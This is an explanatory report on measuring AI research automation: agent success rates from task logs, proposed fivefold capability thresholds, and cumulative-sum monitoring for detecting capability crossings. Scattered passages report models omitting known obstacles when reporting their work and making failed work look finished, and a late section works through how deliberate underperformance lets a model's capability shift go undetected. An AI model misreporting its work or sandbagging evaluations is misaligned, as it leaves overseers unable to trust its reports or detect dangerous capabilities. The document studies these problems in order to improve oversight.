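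The mix of tasks can also get easier. The September report describes notable growth since January in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work agents do best. Suppose a team uses agents only for monitoring, where they succeed 79 per cent of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25 per cent of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success rises from 36 to 52 per cent even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI's 23-point rise could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

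OpenAI could publish the series with the March mix held constant, but this would correct only for differences that its categories capture. A better check would be to save a few hundred of the March requests, with a copy of the code they referred to, and give them to each new generation of agents. This private benchmark would eventually saturate, but for a year or so it would distinguish improvements in the agents from changes in the requests.

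### Who judges the work

The classifier's error rate can change too. Suppose agents really succeed on 30 per cent of tasks. If the classifier mistakes 5 per cent of the failures for successes, OpenAI would record a success rate of 33.5 per cent. If it mistakes 20 per cent of them, the recorded rate would be 44 per cent. The error rate could rise because OpenAI changes the classifier, or because agents get better at making failed work look finished. The second possibility is a concern because OpenAI found that both of its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Running one version of the classifier over old and new sessions, and having people check a sample, would show how large the problem is.

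OpenAI also controls the logs, the categories and the decision to publish. It updated its methodology between the September and November reports, so joining the two series is risky. Outsiders can't redo the calculation because the sessions contain confidential research. The company does argue that the law should require AI developers to report such indicators, and it has published more of this kind of data than its competitors.

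### Other ways to track the automation of research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed a broader set of metrics in March. They argue that benchmarks focus on software engineering and reveal little about how much research companies have in fact automated, or whether people can still oversee it. These are the main proposals:

| What a company would learn | Metrics |
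|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the research | Tests on AI research tasks; randomised trials comparing humans and AI |
| How far it does so in practice | Staff surveys; use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time |
| Whether the organisation is changing | Number of researchers; how computing power is divided among uses; capital's share of research spending; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |
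| Whether oversight is keeping up | Reviews of how well past oversight worked; incidents in which AI subverts its instructions or controls |

Chan and colleagues expect no single metric to be reliable, but think several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work, the combination would be more worrying than either change alone. Some of the metrics also avoid the problem of the shifting task mix. Capital's share of spending, for example, depends on prices but not on which tasks researchers delegate. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September.

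Chan and colleagues also ask companies to compare how fast AI is automating safety research and capabilities research. OpenAI's reports address this only briefly. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, but that figure measures human effort and doesn't show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up other research. For figures too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

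Anthropic tracks the share of its research that AI leads. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. This measure takes into account work that nobody delegates to AI, which OpenAI's success rates leave out. But it depends on a judgment about what counts as leading, and a small change in that definition could change the figure a lot.

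### GPT-6.2 Astra and the self-improvement threshold

On the day of its November report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and determined that Astra, but not Sol, met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In July, none of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reached High. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model it has deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached the threshold earlier. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra crossed the threshold, but doubts that the company's extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

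The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines this threshold as an effect equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI has polled its own researchers on almost exactly this comparison, and Infobae reports that 27 of 28 would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. Polling staff about their own tools has the usual weaknesses, but moderate bias would not reverse such a lopsided result.

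OpenAI's capability index provides little evidence that progress has accelerated. The company built the index, its own version of the ECI called the OECI, from public and internal benchmarks, and covers it in the GPT-6.2 system card. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the OECI since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the industry from late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17 per cent higher, and the two scales aren't directly comparable. OpenAI notes that its models score higher on its own version, iXBT reports. The index doesn't contradict the determination, because a model can be as useful as a good engineer even if the pace of progress stays the same.

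Another OpenAI measure does show a sharp change. OpenAI says its models' ability to predict text after the main stage of training improved much more steeply in 2026. It attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only part to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Interviews with staff fit that account. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers said people came up with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

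### Do the logs refute the benchmark forecasts?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that data from real work should replace forecasts based on benchmarks. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He uses these task lengths to calculate his 33- and 41-fold gaps between benchmarks and real work. He adds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

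Part of the gap may come from METR's human times. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If OpenAI's estimates are for such an expert, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold, so he is right that this wouldn't close it. The rest could come from the extrapolation, messier tasks, or the requirement that nobody intervenes. A researcher may interrupt an agent just to clarify a vague request, while METR's tasks come with complete instructions.

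His point about growth is weaker. By the rule of thumb he cites, the 80 per cent horizon doubles with every five index points, so at 16.4 points a year it should have slightly more than doubled between June and October. Four months is a short time in which to detect that the horizon hadn't doubled, especially if researchers were handing over harder tasks.

The result also depends on the success rate. The table comes from fitting METR's time-horizon curve to OpenAI's two published length bands, treating the tasks in one as 2.8 hours long and those in the other as 5.7 hours long.

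| Horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

These estimates are rough, particularly at 80 per cent, where the curve is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than two hours. But they suggest that the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the four months METR has recently found on its own tasks. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Naam's 80 per cent figure is therefore more relevant than the 50 per cent one mainly for agents that work unattended.

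Naam's case is strongest against the claim that AI can already replace researchers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents received the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars in computing credits and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' attempts and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within a day, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that the attempts were written by AI, but the failures match the weakness in judgement that METR found in November.

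The logs are much weaker evidence about a rate threshold. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, even though staff there said AI mostly assisted them. Naam doesn't dispute the speedup, but cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Task logs from Anthropic would help test that explanation, but the company hasn't released any as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam calls this irresponsible for a developer so close to its own threshold.

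## A proposed common rule: five times the earlier rate of progress

OpenAI's task logs and Anthropic's capability index each cover one company, and nobody can compare them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that would apply to every developer and that outsiders could check. For automated research, a company would cross the threshold if AI sped up its progress to at least five times the earlier rate for at least three months. Most of the calculation needs only a list of scores and release dates. But doubling the pace, which is the threshold Anthropic set for itself, would not be enough to cross this one.

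### Where five times and three months come from

The paper starts from wording that companies already use. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling over a year. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. Anterola and colleagues looked for a minimum that all three had implicitly accepted and would leave any company free to set a stricter one.

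They chose three months by comparing how much extra progress each pace produces. A company that moves at twice the old pace for a year finishes one year ahead of the old trend. At five times the old pace, it gains four extra months of progress each month, so it is a year ahead after three months. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two years of extra progress instead of one. The comparison also assumes that progress in 2024 was as fast as the average for 2018–2024, the baseline Anthropic originally used.

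A company that crosses the fivefold threshold will usually meet the twofold one too, because three months at five times the old pace and nine months at the old pace add up to 24 months of progress in a year. But a company could improve at twice the old pace for five years, gaining five extra years of progress, without ever crossing the fivefold threshold.

### Looking back over several releases

The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, because METR's time horizon was close to saturation. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the pace between two consecutive models is:

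r_n = (C_n − C_{n−1}) / (t_n − t_{n−1})

The rule counts only models that beat all of the company's earlier ones. It is triggered if r_n is at least five times the baseline rate, r_0, and the models are at least three months apart.

A company that released a better model every month would never meet the second condition, however fast it improved. The authors therefore add a version that compares the newest model with the one k releases earlier:

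r_{n,k} = (C_n − C_{n−k}) / (t_n − t_{n−k})

The table applies it to a company with monthly releases and a baseline of 15 points a year, looking back three releases.

| Gain per release | Gain over three months | Points a year | Multiple of baseline | Rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3.75 | 15 | 1.0 | No |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 30 | 2.0 | No |
| 6 | 18 | 72 | 4.8 | No |
| 6.5 | 19.5 | 78 | 5.2 | Yes |

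The three-month minimum prevents false alarms when two models come out close together. Claude Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, and its gain over that model was almost ten times as fast as a baseline of 15 points a year. Measured from Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, the gain was only 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, according to Epoch AI's scores.

Anterola and colleagues note that if the pace never falls, it is enough to compare a new model with the most recent one that is at least three months old. That shortcut can miss a jump followed by slower progress. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 6 points more than o1-mini, released 96 days earlier, which is a pace of 23 points a year. But o1 scored 13.6 points more than the August version of GPT-4o, released 133 days before o1, which is a pace of 37 points a year. A common rule would have to specify which comparisons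 to use.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

The paper tests the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read off a chart in Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview scored 161 and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.7, below the threshold of five, so Mythos Preview did not cross it.

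But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reasoning model, so this baseline already includes much of the speedup from reasoning models. Other periods give very different baselines. Epoch AI estimates that the best public models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024.

| Baseline | Points a year | Mythos Preview's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Best reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 3.1 |
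| Best public models before April 2024 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Best non-reasoning models | 6 | 7.3 |

The lower three rows are rough because they compare a score on Anthropic's index with a rate of progress on Epoch's. Still, the last two would reverse the conclusion. The companies' wording doesn't settle which baseline to use. Anthropic's original baseline began in 2018, but Epoch's data go back only to December 2021 and are highly uncertain before 2023. OpenAI's baseline is 2024, when the best public score rose by about 16 points, mostly after the first reasoning models appeared in September.

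Under the proposal, the baseline period stays fixed, whichever period is chosen. If progress sped up by 50 per cent a year and each year's pace became the next year's baseline, the ratio would always be 1.5. After four years, the company would be moving at five times its original pace without crossing the threshold. Companies and regulators would do best to agree on a period before they know whether it would put a company over the threshold.

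### Measurement error with a twofold and a fivefold rule

Epoch's interval for Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. If the scores are three months apart, the annual rate calculated from them has a standard error of 11.3 points a year, or 0.75 times a baseline of 15 points a year. The example's cases on either side of the line, 4.8 and 5.2 times the baseline, are therefore only about half a standard error apart.

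The next table shows how often each rule would fire in a single three-month window.

| True pace, as a multiple of baseline | Twofold rule fires | Fivefold rule fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | practically never |
| 2 | 50% | practically never |
| 3 | 91% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 9% |
| 5 | practically always | 50% |
| 6 | practically always | 91% |

Any rule misses half the cases in which the true pace is exactly at its threshold. The twofold rule's threshold is also only 1.3 standard errors above ordinary progress, so three months of data aren't enough to tell whether the pace has doubled. Over a full year the standard error falls to 0.19, which makes a doubling easy to distinguish from ordinary progress, though a pace of 1.9 times the earlier rate would still be hard to tell from 2.

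These figures treat the errors in the two scores as independent and the baseline as exact. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model's interval describes its position relative to the two models that anchor the scale. Recent models probably share some of that error, and the shared part cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. The baseline is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated the frontier trend at 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That uncertainty alone could turn a measured multiple of 5 into anything from 4.1 to 6.1.

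The fivefold rule avoids false alarms by ignoring smaller accelerations that could matter a lot. METR estimated Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times the old pace, and the upper end of its interval was 2.8. At 1.9 times the old pace, a company gains almost a year of extra progress every year, close to the amount the paper's derivation treats as a crossing. Cotra argues that if such an acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Even if that forecast is far too fast, waiting for three months at a fivefold pace could use up much of the time left to respond.

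Anterola and colleagues call their threshold conservative because, like Anthropic's slope ratio, it measures only past progress. They consider this a reason for every company to accept it as a minimum, but it is also a reason not to use it as the only alarm. A doubling over a year could trigger an investigation, and a fivefold pace could require safeguards without further debate.

### Gains that AI did not cause

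The formula measures the speed of progress regardless of its cause. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, and o1's gain over GPT-4o was 6.2 times that rate, enough to cross the threshold in December 2024. The likely cause was a new way of training and running models, not automated research. If the baseline is 15 points a year, the same gain is only 2.5 times as fast and does not cross the threshold.

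The paper suggests checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also accelerated, and whether the company began using much more computing power for training or experiments. Better scores on research tasks would show that AI could have helped, but not that it did. To learn more, an evaluator needs internal records like those METR saw at Anthropic. Evaluators would therefore still depend on insiders to determine the cause, although a common rule was supposed to reduce that dependence.

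The paper also proposes avoiding the question by acting on fast progress regardless of its cause. Defences against misuse have less time to adapt when models improve quickly, whoever did the research. This is a good argument for more frequent testing and tighter security, but a weaker one for closely monitoring AI systems that do research, because a company needs that monitoring only to the extent that AI systems do its research.

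### Incentives to adjust the index

Companies normally want high scores, but one close to the threshold might prefer its progress to look slower. It could delay a release. A gain of 19 points in three months is 5.1 times a baseline of 15 points a year, while the same gain over four months is 3.8 times the baseline. The authors would therefore prefer to date models by when they became available inside the company, and they say outside audits may be necessary. A company could also lower its new model's score by testing it with weaker tools or less computing power.

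The choice of benchmarks also affects the multiple. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although no question has changed. They also looked for signs that companies tune their models to the benchmarks they publicise. Models scored 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, about 3 points on the public index, but the difference was not statistically significant. If a company gained 3 points that way within three months, its multiple would rise by about 0.8. An increase of that size could easily determine whether a twofold rule is triggered, but would less often do so for a fivefold rule.

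Anterola and colleagues cite another check, in which Ho and colleagues recalculated the trend with 100 random selections of benchmarks. The slope was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This supports the trend over several years, but it doesn't test a comparison between two models three months apart.

An outside group such as Epoch is better suited to keeping the index than the companies whose models it measures, although Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues that set out the method. Epoch would still struggle to keep up with a fivefold acceleration. At that pace, models would gain about 19 points in three months, and a model needs only about 13 points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10 and 90 per cent, so the newest model might get no index score until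 someone wrote harder tests.

### Thresholds based on expected harm

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose thresholds based on harm instead of speed. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They do this with and without AI, add up the differences, and adjust the total for how widely the company makes the model available.

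For ransomware attacks on large companies, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and that Mythos Preview would add 10 per cent if anyone could use it. With a 60 per cent success rate and $4 million in damage per successful attack, the extra 5,000 attempts would cost $12 billion a year. Across ten kinds of attack, the estimated total is $67.9 billion a year with public access and $0.32 billion with access only for vetted customers. The paper compares these annual totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's law that applies to a single incident.

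The dollar amounts are illustrative because the authors chose most of the inputs. The 60 per cent figure comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, but multiplying their estimates for the separate stages gives only 8 per cent. They acknowledge this discrepancy but do not resolve it.

A model crosses their proposed cyber threshold by completing all 32 steps of the simulated attack using at most 100 million tokens. The threshold doesn't depend on the dollar amounts.

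| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps rose before any model finished, so it could serve as an alert threshold. To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, the proposed rule requires the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero. But with the exact method used to calculate the bound, a single success lifts it above zero, so the requirement has no effect. If the bound had to exceed 5 per cent, a model would need three successes in ten runs.

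These two models also show why comparable thresholds matter. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber capabilities and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no formal cyber threshold. Anthropic limited access to the model anyway. The proposed threshold would have applied to both models.

For biological weapons, the paper uses the same formula but gives no number. Cyberattacks leave records of how often they happen, how often they succeed and what they cost, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody could check the estimates against real cases. The paper also reports finding no test that covers the whole process, can still distinguish between the best models and has been validated across companies. In Anthropic's trials, people's scores were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and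 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Without confidence intervals, it is unclear whether any of these changes is real. The paper recommends that experts estimate AI's effect on each stage separately, especially the practical laboratory stages, where current tests are least informative.

No existing body could enforce these thresholds across companies. California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for falling short of a shared minimum. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies judge their risks relative to competitors, so standards could slip everywhere at once. They also calculate that a company would score 54 per cent on their criteria, far more than any company scores now, if it adopted the best practice of each of its peers. Much of a stronger common minimum could therefore come from commitments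 at least one company has already made.

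## Repeated tests as a detector: delay, false alarms and small changes that add up

Two scores measured three months apart can't reliably show whether progress has doubled. A longer series of tests gives more information if the results are added up instead of judged one at a time. Factories have had rules for doing this since the 1950s. These rules can catch drift that every individual test misses, but their usual settings make them slow for a company that releases only a few major models a year.

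### How late a set of tests notices a crossing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, calculated how long imperfect tests can miss a crossing. They assume that danger lies on a single scale and that testers can order their tests by the severity of the danger each one detects. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, r, the rate at which the tests there detect a danger that is present. A test for a danger beyond the system's true level never succeeds, so there are no false alarms. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test has succeeded, so it is a lower bound on the true level.

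If the threshold is at level y* and AI systems have since reached level y, the probability that no test has revealed the crossing is:

P(undetected) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

With a constant sensitivity k, this is e^(−k(y − y*)). Each further step of progress gives the tests another chance to notice.

The paper's illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and systems advance one level per time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other, and the published results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. In the last two rows, sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests.

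| Tests | Average delay when detected, in steps | Crossing still undetected at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive throughout | 0.5 | under 0.01% |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 | 8% |
| Sensitive up to level 6 | just under 0.5 | 9% |
| Weak up to level 6 | 1.3 | 41% |

The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second, although the tests are worse, because the average includes only the crossings that the tests catch. The worse tests never catch the crossings that the better tests would have caught late. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings would wrongly conclude that the worse tests were better. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80 per cent.

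Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's limited testing budget between tests for dangers near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who work only near the frontier depend on knowing where it is. If they underestimate it, they aim the next tests too low as well, and the errors accumulate. Testers who work only on a distant threshold can't see systems approaching it. They may even cut their budget because nothing seems to be happening, and then have no time to prepare a response. Bova and colleagues also warn that a developer that starts late has to spend more in less time for even a moderate chance of detection.

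The advice is sensible, but the numbers behind it are illustrative, and the authors write that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Danger can't be measured on a single scale, since a system that can both plan far ahead and deceive people may be more dangerous than one would expect from either ability alone. Real tests also produce false positives, and their sensitivity may change as systems improve. The authors found it hard to infer sensitivities from the published evaluations they looked at, by METR and another testing group, Apollo Research.

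The formula also assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting the crossing. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all the weak tests share a flaw, such as poor elicitation, that hides the ability completely. The chance of missing the crossing is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.08, or about 26 per cent instead of 8, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 20 per cent.

### Adding up small deviations

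The formula describes how tests miss things, but not what a tester should do about a run of slightly high scores. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked on this kind of problem for industrial quality control in the 1940s. In his sequential test, an inspector calculates after each measurement how much more likely the results so far would be if the process were faulty than if it were sound. The inspector stops as soon as this ratio is high or low enough to be convincing. In 1954, E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge adapted the idea to a process that might go wrong at any time.

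Page's cumulative-sum rule keeps a running total, S:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + z_n − k)

Here z_n is the newest result's deviation from the expected trend, in standard deviations, and k is a fixed allowance. The tester raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. The allowance makes the total tend downwards while nothing has changed. The floor at zero keeps the total from falling so far during a long uneventful period that it would hide a later change.

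The best allowance is half the shift the tester wants to detect (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). A common choice is 0.5, for a shift of one standard deviation. The rule follows from Wald's ratio. If errors are normally distributed and the suspected shift is δ, a result z changes the logarithm of the ratio by δz − δ²/2, which equals δ(z − δ/2). Page's total is therefore a running sum of the evidence for a shift, with a floor.

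The table applies an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4 to seven releases.

| Release | Deviation | Deviation minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

The alarm comes at the seventh release. No single deviation exceeds 2, so a tester who judged each release separately and investigated only deviations above 2 would have passed all seven.

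Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend, and Opus 4.7 then scored 1 point above it. If a standard deviation is 2 points, those deviations are 2.9 and 0.5. The total would have risen to 2.4 after Mythos Preview and stayed there after Opus 4.7, below the limit. Another model 5.8 points above the trend would have raised it to 4.8 and set off the alarm, even if Mythos Preview was a one-time gain that the later model kept. An alarm therefore suggests that the old trend no longer holds, but someone still has to find out whether the pace has changed or there was only a one-time gain.

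The rule also doesn't detect when models cross a level threshold at the expected pace. The models stay on the trend line, so the total stays near zero and doesn't trigger an alarm.

### The price of a faster alarm

According to tables from the statistics software company SAS, a rule that watches for shifts in one direction, with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, produces a false alarm every 335 results on average when the process hasn't changed. A rule that watches both directions produces one every 168 results, but a developer looking for faster progress needs to watch only one direction.

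For comparison, the middle column shows a rule that uses each result alone and raises an alarm above 2.75 standard deviations, a threshold that gives the same rate of false alarms.

| Real shift, in standard deviations | Results until alarm, judging each alone | Results until alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 335 | 335 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 27 |
| 1 | 25 | 8.4 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
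| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Adding up the results makes detection about three times as fast for small shifts and slightly slower for a very large one. A developer can use both rules, though this would produce somewhat more false alarms.

A factory may take 335 measurements in a day, but a company that releases a major model every two months would need 56 years to take that many at one measurement per release. The next table converts the SAS figures to this two-month schedule for several limits, again with an allowance of 0.5.

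| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 years | 9 months |
| 3 | 20 years | 13 months |
| 4 | 56 years | 17 months |
| 5 | 155 years | 21 months |

The usual limit of 4 or 5 seems far too high for capability thresholds. A false alarm that leads to an unnecessary investigation every six years does little harm compared with eight more months of delay. In the seven-release example, a limit of 2 would have produced an alarm at the fourth release.

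Better measurements shorten the delay without adding false alarms. If a developer averages four independent tests of each model, the error halves, so a shift of one standard deviation becomes a shift of two. With a limit of 4, this cuts the average delay from 8.4 releases to 3.3. Noise mattered most in simulations by Ho and colleagues. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while an eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

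These figures are for a shift that appears at once and then stays the same size. With an acceleration, each new model is further above the old line than the last, and Ho and colleagues point out that a real acceleration might begin gradually instead of at a single breakpoint. Suppose the pace doubles from 15 to 30 index points a year, a standard deviation is 2 points and releases are two months apart. Ignoring chance errors, the first three models are 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 standard deviations above the line. The cumulative sum reaches 6 at the third release, six months after the change, and both it and the rule that judges each result alone raise an alarm at that release. With monthly releases, the cumulative sum takes four months and the other rule five. The cumulative sum's advantage is therefore much larger for a small, lasting lead than for a doubled pace. A developer can calculate the delay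 for gradual change before choosing its settings, for example with the software that Knoth (2024) describes in *Statistical Process Control*.

Without a running rule, the delay can be even longer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, but its data include a model from November 2025, so the analysis was finished at least 19 months after the change.

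Repeated testing also creates false alarms. If a test wrongly reports a change 5 per cent of the time, and a developer runs it at ten releases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes a measure of evidence that avoids this. When nothing has changed, the measure behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favour the gambler. Someone who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. An auditor who reports a change only once the measure has grown 20-fold therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

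Page's rule can't offer this guarantee, because any cumulative sum with a fixed limit will eventually give a false alarm. But the guarantee makes late changes slower to detect. In the simplest version, set up for a shift of one standard deviation, ten releases without a shift lower the logarithm of the evidence by about 5. If the shift then occurs, the evidence takes about 16 releases to reach the alarm level, compared with 8.4 for the cumulative sum with a limit of 4. The guarantee is more useful for an audit with a definite question than for years of monitoring for a change that could come at any time.

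### Comparing with a model that doesn't change

Some gradual changes are easy to catch without statistics. Suppose a developer gives a new model a full assessment only if it scores more than 3 points above the previous one. If each of the next ten releases gains 2.5 points, none of them gets a full assessment, even though the tenth scores 25 points higher than the model the series started from. On Epoch AI's public index, 25 points is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

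If the developer had compared each release with the starting model, the second release would have been 5 points ahead and received a full assessment. Measurement error adds to the advantage of comparing with the starting model. A gain of 2.5 points between releases is smaller than the standard error of 2.8 for the difference between two scores, so a tester could honestly report that no release was measurably better than the last. The total gain of 25 points over the starting model is almost nine times that standard error.

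The developer will eventually want to move the reference point. This is safe if the full assessment measures how far the new model is from the threshold. If the assessment relies on similarity to an earlier model, as some of Anthropic's biological weapons verdicts partly did, moving the reference again lets small changes add up undetected. Keeping the oldest reference as well requires little more than storing its results.

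Some proposals for monitoring ordinary software have the same weakness. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deployed language models, measures drift as the share of a saved set of requests that two consecutive versions handle differently, for example by answering instead of abstaining. If each of ten updates changes the outcome for a different 2 per cent of requests, each comparison shows a 2 per cent change, but the last version differs from the first on 20 per cent of requests. The developer could detect this total change by applying the same formula to the first and latest versions. The formula also misses answers that improve without changing type, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

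*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever a company changes the model, its prompts or the documents it searches. The same method would also work for capability thresholds, until the test set saturates.

### When the results can't be trusted

The standard figures apply only when the standard deviation is known, and a developer with few models can only estimate it. Anthropic fitted its April trend line to eight models, and with so few points the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate. If it is 1.5 times the estimate, a limit of 4 produces a false alarm about every 42 releases instead of every 335. Epoch AI had a related difficulty in its industry-wide study, where the main constraint was finding benchmarks that covered a long enough series of models.

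Work logs contain far more data. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes scoring each interaction with a deployed model and monitoring the scores for a change. An alarm could lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. A developer could monitor the success of delegated research tasks this way, but the results wouldn't all be independent, because users adapt to earlier answers, as Xie notes, and one team may submit hundreds of similar requests in a week.

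Scores from successive models also share errors, since companies tend to reuse training methods and tune for the same benchmarks. If half of each model's error carries over to the next, the standard deviation of totals over many releases is about 1.7 times what it would be with independent errors. The false alarm rate is then much higher than the one listed in the tables. Estimating how strongly the errors are linked can solve part of this problem, but it requires still more data.

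A new test suite, or a new version of the AI system that grades the answers, can shift scores even when the tested system hasn't changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in AI systems that mark essays, and in all five the newer version was measurably stricter or more lenient. The direction varied even within one company's models, so a standard correction wouldn't work. A developer that changes its tests or its grader has to recalculate the earlier scores before continuing the running total.

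Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct. Suppose new models' true ability is 1.5 standard deviations above the trend. The cumulative sum would detect this after about 5 releases if the models performed at full ability. If they underperform by 1 standard deviation, the measured shift is 0.5 and the average delay grows to 27 releases. If they underperform by the full 1.5, the cumulative sum detects nothing. A fixed reference doesn't help, because the error is in the new model's score. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* warns that developers could conclude that their systems are becoming safer when the opposite is true.

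### Use outside AI thresholds

No AI developer or government testing institute appears to have published a cumulative-sum rule, or any other sequential test, for its capability thresholds. Ho and colleagues come closest with their breakpoint method, but they call it ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing might reduce its false alarms.

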